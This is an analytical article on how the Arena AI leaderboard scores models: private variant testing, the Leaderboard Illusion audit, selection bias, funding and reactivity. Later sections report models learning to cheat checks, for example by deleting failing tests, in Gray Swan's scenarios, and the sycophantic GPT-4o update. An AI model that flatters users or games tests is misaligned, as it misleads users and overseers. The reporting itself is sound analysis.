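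Arena has chosen different defaults for different boards. In August 2025 it noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made ordinary Bradley-Terry scores the default for search while it studied the difference. This was sensible, because a longer search answer may contain more of the sources that the user asked for. But these scores gave models credit for the effect of style on votes, while the default chat scores did not. Arena had to choose a default for search before it knew how much of that effect was bias.

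### Position and previous turns

Arena began to correct for two biases in May 2026, and the bias towards the answer on the left is much easier to judge than the other. An answer's position on the screen does not affect its usefulness, so hardly anyone would object to removing the effect. If the site places models at random, the bias favours no model in the long run, but it still makes the votes noisier.

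The term for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns is harder to justify as only a correction of error. These models' advantage may come partly from voters being used to a certain style, but part of it may be real if a model continues a conversation better when the earlier answers resemble its own.

The 2025 data contain a hint of this. After a vote, Arena let users continue the conversation with two new models, which received the winning answer as context. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds than in the first, but the drop was smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. OpenAI's models showed no such consistent pattern. The data can't show whether Gemini models wrote better answers when following another Gemini model or whether voters liked the continuity.

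Arena still had a good reason to add the term. In an ordinary chat the user picks the model, so the most popular companies would have supplied the earlier turns, and received the bonus, most often. Their popularity would then have raised their scores. But for someone who plans to use only one company's models, the adjustment may remove a real benefit.

### Accuracy and agreeableness

Tone strongly affects votes. In April 2025, Arena had a language model label the tone of each chatbot's answers, and added tone and emoji count to the style equation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

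Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena says this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. A harsh tone is what those users asked for, so a model that stays polite has failed at the task.

These figures show that voters like warmth, which is different from liking agreement. A cheerful answer can still correct the user's mistake. Arena told the labelling model to ignore the users' messages, so the labels could not show which answers had told people what they wanted to hear.

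Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, tested judges more directly by giving them answers with deliberate flaws. The judges, who included crowd workers, experts and language models, rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. A false date is harder to notice than bad grammar because it looks just like a true one.

Replacing voters with AI judges does not remove the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

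In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that checks facts directly instead of using style to infer that voters might have missed an error. Arena says it samples battles, splits each answer into separate claims and keeps those that can be checked on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider margin counts as a stronger win.

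Arena then looks for the strengths that minimise

(1 − w) × preference loss + w × factuality loss

where each loss measures how badly the strengths predict one kind of result, and w is 25%. It also scales the factual results so that they vary as much as the human votes do, which keeps a difference in spread from acting as a hidden weight.

By the launch, Arena had checked more than two million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. On the text board, the average answer contained five claims, and 87% of claims were true. Models that people preferred tended to be more factual, but the correlation was weak. This may be partly because the models differ little in factuality, which makes a correlation harder to see. Even so, a high place on the ordinary board is poor evidence that a model gets its facts right.

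With more weight on factuality, OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. Over time, voters had come to prefer newer models from almost every company, but only OpenAI's had become steadily more factual. The most factual Gemini models were still those of the 2.5 series, from 2025.

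The new measure does not settle how much accuracy should count. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defends the 25% weight as enough to keep unreliable models from the top while respecting what people prefer. Users can't change the weight, and the factuality ranking is off by default. Arena also warns that its fact-checking is pedantic. Only someone with a great deal at stake would choose a nearly empty answer that is completely true over a very helpful one that is 90% true.

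Another choice is how to score an answer that makes no checkable claims. If the other answer does make such claims, the two tie when those claims are true overall, and the answer without claims wins when they are false. A model that never made a checkable claim would therefore never lose a factual comparison, and only the human votes would keep it from the top of the ranking.

Averaging the scores of individual claims also makes length matter again. An answer with one true claim and one false one averages about 50%. If the model adds eight obvious truths, the average rises to about 90%, but the reader still gets the same false claim.

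## Private testing and the choice of the best-scoring variant

Style control and fact-checking change how Arena scores a model, but they don't account for how the developer picked that model. A company preparing a release often has several finished versions that differ slightly in their training. It can enter each on Arena as a private variant, an unreleased version tested under an anonymous label. Arena tells the company how each variant scored. The company can then release the one voters liked best, and the public never sees the other scores.

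In April 2025, Willison wrote about a new audit that accused Arena of letting a few large companies choose their own best results. He wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being evaluated based on Arena's scores.

### The audit

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of about two million battles, covering 243 public models from 42 developers. Arena leaves private variants out of the records it releases, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking the models who had trained them. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these questions should not have affected any scores.

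In the run-up to the release of Llama 4, responses from 27 private variants on the main board identified them as Meta's. Google had ten variants and Amazon had seven. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on the board for models that can read images. According to the version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Meta then made one model public, and it ranked second.

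Asking a model who trained it is a rough way to identify its developer. Arena was testing some routers of its own, and most of them identified themselves as ChatGPT. Another company's model built on Llama could similarly have been counted as Meta's. The researchers also failed to identify 14 variants and probably missed others. In its reply, Arena disputed several of the audit's figures, but not the count of 27 variants for Meta.

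The researchers had an interest in the outcome, which is a good reason to compare each of their claims with Arena's answer. Eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the board, and another worked at the Allen Institute for AI, whose models were rarely shown to voters, according to the paper. The researchers disclose Cohere's participation and say the study began after one of its models seemed to be getting few battles.

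### How luck favours the best of several scores

A model's score is its true strength plus an error that depends on which votes happened to come in. Suppose a company enters two identical variants with a true strength of 1,500 points. Each score is as likely to be too high as too low. Both are too low only a quarter of the time, so the higher score is above 1,500 three times out of four.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average gap between the two scores is 2/√π times the standard error, or 11.3 points. The midpoint of the two scores is right on average, and the higher score is half a gap above it. Choosing the higher score therefore gains

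10/√π ≈ 5.6 points

on average, although the variants are identical.

The gain grows with the number of variants. If F(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that N independent scores all fall below x is F(x)ᴺ. With 27 variants, the best score is equally likely to be above or below x when F(x)²⁷ = ½, which makes F(x) about 0.975. That point is 19.5 points above the true strength, and the average gain is slightly higher:

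| Identical variants tested | Average gain from choosing the best score |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. More votes reduce the benefit, because it is proportional to the standard error. According to Singh and colleagues, a score based on n votes in even battles has a standard error of about 347/√n points, so the error falls to 10 points after about 1,200 votes. Arena currently requires at least 1,000 votes before it treats a score as stable.

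Twenty points is a lot at the top of the table, where it can exceed the gap between first and second place.

### Luck and lasting differences

Real variants are not identical, so the best score also reflects real differences. Let σ_d be the standard deviation of the variants' true strengths and σ_e the standard error of each score. The best score then exceeds the variants' average strength by about

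c × √(σ_d² + σ_e²)

where c depends on the number of variants and is about 2 for 27 of them. On average, a share σ_d²/(σ_d² + σ_e²) of this lead is real and the rest is luck. With 27 variants and a standard error of 10 points, the split is:

| Spread of true strengths (σ_d) | Lead of the best score | Real difference | Luck |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

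Luck matters less when the variants differ more, because the best score then usually belongs to one of the best variants.

The company chose its variant because of the votes cast before the release, so only those votes are biased in its favour. If Arena keeps them in the calculation, new votes reduce the bias gradually. Suppose a variant's score is 20 points too high by luck after 1,200 votes, and the variant then collects 2,400 more after its release. The old votes are still a third of the total, so the score is still almost seven points too high. Arena could remove the bias at once by counting only votes cast after the release, though the margin of error would be wider for the first few weeks.

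Real differences between variants remain however many people vote. Arena regards this as a benefit of private testing, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is right for people who want what Arena's voters want. But if 27 variants write equally good code and differ only in how warm they sound, a warm one will probably win because Arena's voters like warmth, and fresh votes will confirm its lead for the same reason. A company that uses the model to process invoices gains nothing from this choice. Style control would not correct the score, since it does not adjust for tone.

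Private testing can also change which developer comes first. Suppose company A's variants have an average strength of 1,490 with a spread of 10 points, and company B's have an average of 1,500. A tests 27 variants and releases the best, while B picks one without testing. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, A can expect a score of about 1,518 and B a score of 1,500. After many fresh votes, A's score falls to about 1,504, which is still ahead of B's.

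Voters do slightly prefer the model that A released, so A's final lead is not a statistical error. But B may well have had a better model that it didn't release. The ranking is therefore fair to someone choosing between the two products, but poor evidence that A is better at building models.

### Two live tests

Nobody outside Arena and the companies knows how the private variants scored, so Singh and colleagues ran their own tests with Cohere's models. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena they were the same. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both strong candidates for release.

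| Models entered | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Models ranked between them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 17 | 4 |
| Different versions of Aya Vision 32B | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 38 | 9 |

The two figures after each ± sign show how far the 95% interval extends on either side of the score. Arena complained that the researchers had left the intervals out of their original report, and the revised paper includes them.

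Arena is right that the intervals for the identical copies overlap and that the gap is ordinary noise. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so two identical models would differ by at least 17 points roughly a quarter of the time. But this does not refute the researchers' point that a company could benefit from noise by keeping the higher score. If Cohere had released only the copy that scored 1069, it would have placed four ranks higher with the same model.

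The intervals for the different versions also overlap, but that doesn't show the versions are equally strong. If two versions were equally strong, a gap of 38 points or more would occur only about 3% of the time. The versions probably did differ, though one pair isn't enough to establish by how much. Cohere considered both good enough to release, so it could reasonably have used a single round of private testing to choose between them.

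### The disputed simulation

The researchers also simulated the effect of testing many variants, and this is the weakest part of the paper. One summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from testing 20. These figures cannot both describe the same simulation, since testing more variants should produce a larger gain. The abstract of the NeurIPS version gives neither figure.

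Arena rightly objected that the researchers had chosen the variance of the simulated scores arbitrarily and that this variance determines the result. If scores are normally distributed, choosing the best of 20 variants gains 50 points on average only when the standard deviation is about 27 points. Gaining 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65, which would be a very large spread for the final candidates of one model.

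Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and the gain then shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. For the same case, with identical variants, an appendix by Singh and colleagues gives 17.7 points. Their approximation, √(2 ln N), is too high for 50 variants, and the exact multiplier reduces their figure to about 14. Ties would lower it further, because a vote that counts as half a win for each side adds less noise than a full win or loss. If a third of the votes were ties, the gain would be a little under 12 points, close to Arena's figure.

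The two sides therefore roughly agree about the effect of luck, and Arena's estimate of it is the better one. But it is harder to defend calling the gain minimal when seven points can separate first place from second.

Arena and Singh and colleagues still disagree about how to treat real differences in strength between variants, which Arena's 11-point figure leaves out. Singh and colleagues count the best variant's entire lead as bias, including the part that reflects its greater strength. Selection is a more accurate term for that part. Its usual size depends on how much companies' variants differ, and only Arena has enough private scores to work this out. Arena could publish the typical spread without naming any model or company.

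### Who could test

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few developers. They found no private variants from academic labs. They also cite indirect evidence that the practice predates their data. An experimental Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took first place on the 21st. A company can hardly develop a new model from scratch in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

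Arena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It said large companies tested more because they built more models. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

The comparison with Cohere is weak evidence of equal access, because Cohere had never tested privately before the audit and entered variants partly to study the practice. Arena also weakened its claim about disclosure by promising, in the same reply, that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which implies that the existing policy did not. The researchers say they learned of the practice from Arena's staff, after asking in November 2024 why their model appeared so rarely.

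Arena had disclosed that private testing existed, but had not clearly disclosed that a company could run many tests in parallel and keep the best. The researchers were right to object to that, but they did not show that Arena had refused anyone private testing.

### Battles and data

Each battle also gives the developers of both models a prompt from a real user. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep every prompt it receives. Developers whose models run elsewhere could ask Arena for a fifth of the data involving their models. The researchers found that training on this data improved results on a test made from Arena prompts.

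"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%, based on how many battles their models had taken part in. The 83 open-weight models, whose licences restrict use or whose developers keep part of the work private, together received 29.7%. Another 41 models with fully open licences received 8.9%.

Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the board, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides define "open" differently. The researchers' figures for the two kinds of open model add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's total. But open models made up about half of the models in the audit, so either total is less than a proportional share.

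Private testing gives a company more data as well as more chances at a high score. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Private testing also takes votes away from public models, because Arena shows new models more often and counts private variants as new.

Some models appeared far more often than others. On its busiest day in the researchers' sample, 28 February 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took part in 34 of 100 battles (34%). The start-up Reka's only model took part in five of 151 (3.3%) on its busiest day. Because these samples are small, GPT-4.5's true rate that day was probably between 25% and 44%, and the Reka model's could have been anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

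The gap is real, but comparing maximums exaggerates it, because a company with more models in the sample has more chances of an unusually high figure. Choosing the best score exaggerates results for the same reason. OpenAI and Google had many models in the sample, while Reka had only one. GPT-4.5 was also brand new. On an ordinary day, older models from large companies were rare too. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, for example, appeared in three of 175 battles.

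Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That explains much of the pattern, but pleasing visitors and measuring models accurately require different choices about which models to show. In 2024 Arena's researchers had proposed choosing the pairs whose results were most uncertain, but Singh and colleagues found no sign that the site was doing so. Arena's weights are meant to keep uneven sampling from biasing the scores, but they don't give a rarely shown model more votes or its developer more data.

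### Retired models

According to the audit, Arena also retired models without announcing it. The researchers counted a public model as retired if it averaged no more than ten battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They report that Arena had silently retired 205 of the 243 public models, although its official list of retired models had only 47.

The figure of 205 silent retirements is too high. Adding the official retirements would give 252, more than the number of models in the study, so some models must be in both groups. The paper's percentages for each type of licence suggest that 205 is the total number of inactive models, and that about 167 of them were retired silently. That is still more than two thirds of the models in the study. Inactivity was somewhat more common among open models (88% to 89%) than among proprietary ones (80%).

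Leaderboards eventually have to retire old models, since a finite number of votes cannot cover hundreds of models well. But a retired model's score depends on the prompts people typed while it was active, and the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model was unusually good at Russian but was retired in 2023, its score would barely reflect that skill.

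Singh and colleagues simulated a more serious effect, in which retiring one model changes the order of the others. In their simulation, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. Most early battles involve the task that suits B, and most later ones involve the task that suits D. If D retires halfway through, B keeps its early wins and avoids most of the losses it would have had later. This moved B and another model up the ranking and pushed two others down.

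The researchers chose win rates that would make the problem visible, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but not how much it has distorted Arena's. In its reply, Arena did not contest the count of retired models and promised to mark them clearly.

### The rules since the audit

Arena accepted part of the criticism. In its reply, it promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before the release. On 8 September, LMArena (2025) adopted a policy that covered more models. It marked the score of any model tested anonymously before its release as "preliminary", even if the developer had tested only one. But the policy replaced the 2,000-vote threshold with "enough fresh votes", so outsiders cannot tell when the mark should be removed.

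Arena's (2026) policy, last updated on 30 April, keeps that rule and adds another for early releases. A model may now join the board up to two weeks before its general release if people can already use it in Arena's ordinary chat. The developer must announce the arrangement publicly and confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. This rule would have applied to a case like Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta entered in a special version.

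Developers still don't have to publish private scores. Arena sends the results for an unreleased model only to its developer, then removes the model from the site. The developer may also withdraw a variant before the test is finished. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it begins, and Arena publishes the score.

The recommendations of Singh and colleagues have had mixed success:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy of April 2026 |
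|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Not adopted |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the capacity of the site |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Not adopted |
| Favour pairs whose results are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones |
| List all retired models | Adopted in June 2025 |

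In September 2025, a public model's chance of being sampled for a battle still rose with its score and with the uncertainty around that score. The rule now gives public models equal chances, with an exception for new and leading models. Equal chances are fairer to weaker models, but the exception could still allow much of the old practice. Only a fifth of battles must be between two public models, so private variants may take part in up to four fifths.

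Cohere argues that developers should disclose all their attempts. Readers could then see how many variants a company had tried and roughly how much luck to allow for, though the company could still choose the best one. Companies can understandably object that competitors would learn something about unreleased products from the number of variants and their scores. Arena could address most of this concern by waiting until the release and publishing only the number of variants, their average score and the spread.

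LMArena seems to have weakened its commitment to sharing votes. In a passage added to its *Chatbot Arena Policy* in mid-2025, it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year so that others could reproduce it. In the policies of September 2025 and April 2026, it promises only a fraction of the data. Releasing the code helps outsiders check the calculation, but they cannot reproduce the current scores without the votes.

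### Money from the companies on the board

Arena's early funding came from grants and donations, including some from Google's data science platform Kaggle, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Together AI, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*. In May 2025, a month after becoming a company, it raised $100 million at a reported valuation of $600 million, according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025).

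In September 2025, LMArena began selling a service called AI Evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. It gives them a detailed analysis of how models perform, based on feedback from the site's users. When LMArena raised another $150 million in January 2026, it named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with (LMArena, 2026).

| Date | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
|---|---:|---:|
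| May 2025 | – | $600 million (reported) |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | $30 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $100 million | – |
| October 2026 | – | $3.1 billion |

The company had raised a total of $250 million by June, according to The Next Web (2026). Its latest round, announced on 8 October, added $200 million, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. The company's valuation had risen more than fivefold in under 17 months.

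Arena has promised since 2025 to remain neutral. IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* reports that Arena said in its October announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI. Yet Arena earns money from companies whose products it ranks, and a large customer could take its business elsewhere. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest because bond issuers pay for the ratings.

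There is no evidence that Arena has changed a score to please a customer, and it has a strong commercial reason not to, since its evaluations are worth buying only while people trust its judgment. The results don't follow an obvious commercial pattern. Anthropic's models lead the boards for coding and for agents, although the January announcement did not name Anthropic in its list of clients, which was not meant to be complete. On the new board for how well models stick to what users asked and report their work honestly, OpenAI's models took several of the top places and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

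Favouritism would be easier to hide in the rules than in the votes. Arena decides how often to show a new model, when a preliminary score becomes final, which models to retire and how many private variants the site can handle. Reasonable people could disagree about each of these decisions, so one that helped a customer would not look like a mistake. The policy allows every developer to test several variants "subject to our system's constraints", but it doesn't specify who goes first when the site is full or whether paying customers get priority. Outsiders could check for favouritism if Arena published how many variants each company has tested and which companies are customers.

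## How the pursuit of rank changes what developers build

Even a neutral leaderboard would affect the models on it, because developers read it and want to rank higher. Sociologists call this reactivity, the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder developed the idea in a 2007 study of American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year.

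### Reactivity in law schools

Many deans thought the ranking measured their schools badly, and some tried to resist it at first. In the conversation published by Ossandón and colleagues, Espeland explains why they failed. Applicants used the ranking to choose a school, and no dean could stop them. Universities began to ask candidates for dean how they would handle the rankings, and Sauder recalls administrators who knew colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers were too low.

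One of the two mechanisms Espeland and Sauder identified is commensuration. The magazine applied a single formula to every school, so a school that set out to train public-service lawyers, or to admit people whom the profession had shut out, lost places for doing so. In a ranking, a school can also rise only if another falls. Their *Rating the Rankings*, published in Contexts, argues that this drives schools to spend heavily on improving their numbers, whether or not the spending has educational merit.

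The other mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A school that rises in the rankings attracts stronger applicants, whose grades and test scores help it rise again. Between 1996 and 2003, a law school's rank significantly affected prospective students' choices and the school's own admissions. A gap in rank that began as statistical noise could therefore become a real difference between two schools.

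Administrators said they had put more money into marketing, to try to raise their schools' scores in the ranking's reputation survey, and into merit scholarships for applicants who would improve their schools' statistics. Many schools also recruited second-year students from other schools, because the ranking ignored transfer students' grades and test scores.

A similar loop could easily operate among AI developers. First place brings publicity, which brings users, revenue and more prompts to learn from, even if the lead is only seven points. But nobody seems to have measured the loop for AI models as researchers have for law schools.

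### Goodhart's law

People often confuse reactivity with Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone relies on it for control, and Singh and colleagues quote him at the start of their audit of Arena. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Reactivity is a change in behaviour, good or bad, while Goodhart's law describes what happens to the measure. If a law school uses scholarships to attract high-scoring students, its students do have higher scores, so the figure is still accurate, even if poorer applicants lose money they needed. A company that tests many private variants and publishes the luckiest score makes the score less accurate, even if it builds its models as before.

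Suppose a developer has 100 days to improve a model before its release. A day spent on correctness raises the model's Arena score by one point and saves a typical customer one minute a week, while a day spent on charm raises the score by two points but saves only half a minute.

| How the developer spends 100 days | Arena points gained | Minutes saved per week |
|---|---:|---:|
| On correctness | 100 | 100 |
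| On charm | 200 | 50 |

Each extra point represents a minute saved when developers work on correctness, but only 15 seconds when they work on charm, so the switch to charm makes the score a worse guide to usefulness. If two evenly matched rivals both switch, they remain level, but each one's customers save 50 fewer minutes a week. Neither developer can then switch back alone without falling 100 points behind.

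### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta provides the clearest documented case of a developer tailoring a model to Arena's voters. On 5 April 2025 the company released Llama 4 Maverick with downloadable weights and advertised a second-place Arena score of 1,417. In the announcement, Meta credited that score to an "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that the model on Arena gave longer, chattier answers full of emoji.

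Arena responded within days, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It said Meta should have made clearer that the model on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human preferences, and that Meta had interpreted the rules differently from how Arena expected developers to. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its policies.

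A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on Arena. Meta also denied a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. The downloadable Maverick was added to Arena a few days later and ranked 32nd, below several models that were months older.

Arena and Meta agree that Meta built a version for chat, that this version won the votes, and that the public got a different one. Voters did prefer the answers of the model they saw, so 1,417 may have been a fair measure of that model, but it was a mistake to treat it as a measure of the one people could download.

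A difference of 30 places is far more than luck among private variants would normally produce, so the customisation probably accounts for much of it. Some of the experimental version's appeal came from its style, since it fell when Arena adjusted for tone and emoji. But outsiders don't know everything that differed between the two versions. The case shows that a large developer was willing to tailor a model to voters, but because Meta never released the experimental version, outsiders can't test whether it was worse at writing software or answering medical questions.

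### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues looked for that kind of drawback by training a model on mixes with different shares of Arena data. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts taken from Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix. The abstract reports this rise of 26 percentage points as a relative gain of up to 112%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the Arena data brought little or no benefit.

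Arena objected that ArenaHard is not Arena. It has 500 fixed prompts, and an AI judge picks the winners without any human votes. The objection is a good one as far as the size of the effect goes. If people had cast those votes, the change in win rate would be worth about 204 points on Arena's scale:

400 × log₁₀[(0.499/0.501) / (0.235/0.765)] ≈ 204

A model would probably not gain that much on the real leaderboard, particularly because AI judges tend to exaggerate the gaps between models. Singh and colleagues call their estimate conservative because some companies have additional data from their own servers. Those companies might gain more than others, but their extra data doesn't make the AI judge a better substitute for voters.

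The objection does not affect the more basic finding that training a model on one kind of prompt helped it with that kind of prompt. The developers with the most battles get the most training material.

It is less clear whether this is overfitting, meaning improvement on a test that doesn't carry over to other uses. Real people typed the Arena prompts, so a model that handles them better may be more useful to many others who ask similar things. MMLU is also a poor check, because a model could get much better at conversation without learning more of the facts that MMLU tests. A better experiment would have people vote on both models on another site, whose users ask for different things.

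Arena also claimed more broadly that any non-trivial gain in its score has to come from a substantial improvement to the model. That is true only if "improvement" means whatever voters prefer. A company that chose the downloadable Maverick because of the other version's score would not have got that improvement.

### From scoreboard to training objective

So far the developer reads a score and decides what to do about it. In training, a computer can pursue a score directly, millions of times over. Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number predicting how much people will like it. To build one, they ask people to choose between two answers to the same prompt. If x is the prompt and r is the reward, they fit

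P(answer 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, answer 1) − r(x, answer 2)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, and Bakshi and colleagues note that it underlies most reward models of this kind. Arena gives a model one strength across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores a single answer to a single prompt. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version, the best possible result of this training is

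new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a pupil asks for comments on an essay. The model gives candid comments 90% of the time and flattering ones 10% of the time. If 60% of people prefer the flattery, the reward for flattery is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.405. With β at 1, training raises the share of flattering answers only to 14%. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the share rises to 86%.

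On a leaderboard, the same votes would put a flattering model about 70 points ahead of a candid one, but readers could still choose the candid one. After training with the weak penalty, the chatbot would rarely be candid with the 40% who wanted candour. The reward model predicted people's preferences correctly, and the harm came from training the chatbot so strongly to satisfy those preferences.

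Bakshi and colleagues found that people judge near-copies of a model more decisively than the formula predicts. They hypothesize that this might also be a problem for reward models, because two answers from one chatbot are often very similar, but their evidence concerns models, not individual answers.

This can happen without Arena's votes, since most large companies collect their own, and it also happens when the reward comes from an automatic check instead of human opinion. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan thinks models often learn to cheat this way. A model rewarded for passing a check may find a way to pass without doing the task, such as deleting a failing test, even though nobody at the developer wanted it to. In Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, several widely used models had double-digit cheating rates.

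### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described how training on approval went wrong in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users complained that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change in the update had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

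The new version had done well in tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because the figures were positive. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up button, which was whether people liked the answers.

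Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account of its own training. It is fairly credible because OpenAI was admitting a mistake, though a company may still choose the least embarrassing explanation. The account isn't evidence of leaderboard pressure, because the ratings came from OpenAI's own product and OpenAI did not blame a desire for rank. But it shows that rewarding approval can change a real model's character within one update, and that people may dislike the overall result even if they like each answer.

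### What competition for rank gets right

The same pressure can make models better. If Arena's voters prefer correct code and a developer fixes its model's coding errors to win their votes, other users benefit too. Voters and most buyers share many preferences, such as a dislike of answers that are rude, confused or obviously wrong.

A public ranking can also bring attention to a lesser-known developer. Singh and colleagues, who are critical of Arena, mention its influence on the press and link to a Bloomberg article from February 2025. Its headline credited one website with announcing the arrival of the Chinese company DeepSeek before it "blew up". More recently, Moonshot placed third on Artificial Analysis' test of practical work in November 2026. A buyer who had compared only the best-known American brands would have missed Moonshot.

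Neither company is as small as a university laboratory, and the evidence for developers of that size is weaker. A ranking gives these developers a chance to show what their models can do, but they usually have fewer models on Arena, and those models have often appeared in fewer battles, so fewer people see them.

There is better evidence that models have improved in ways that Arena voters' taste for charm can't explain. The best scores on Epoch AI's index, whose benchmarks include mathematics, science and software repair, have been rising by about 14 points a year. Developers may train for those benchmarks too, but an appealing style doesn't help a model solve a physics problem. Nobody can say how much of this progress comes from the pursuit of rank, because developers would compete for customers, researchers and investors even without leaderboards.

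In Arena's own fact-checking, only OpenAI's models had become steadily more factual, which suggests that developers can please voters without improving accuracy. This fits the idea that developers improve what wins votes, but it doesn't prove it, since factual accuracy may be harder to improve than tone. The general claim that leaderboards have made models worse is an inference from a few cases and a plausible mechanism, as is the claim that they have made models better.

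The effect on variety may matter more than the effect on quality. The school choosing between Coder and Tutor benefits from having both on the market. If every prominent leaderboard rewards coding and none rewards teaching, Tutor's developer has good reason to spend the next year on code. The school may then find two models that code carefully and none that teaches well, even though each scores higher than its predecessor. Espeland makes a related point in the interview with Ossandón and colleagues, saying that the original account of reactivity underplayed how numbers help produce what they measure.

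Some organisations hope to put reactivity to good use. Gray Swan, for example, wants developers to respond to its safety tracker by training models not to cheat. It is too early to tell whether this will work, because the tracker is new and the low rates that TechRadar reported for OpenAI and Anthropic came from models that predate it. The danger is that developers will train their models to behave well only in situations that resemble the tracker's 25 scenarios.

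### One number as a safety limit

A developer on a leaderboard wants its score to look good, but would want it to look bad if the score were used to limit what companies may build. This reversal is central to a dispute that began in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed perplexity as a basis for common limits on AI development.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the test records the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

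log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower is better. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives rewards.

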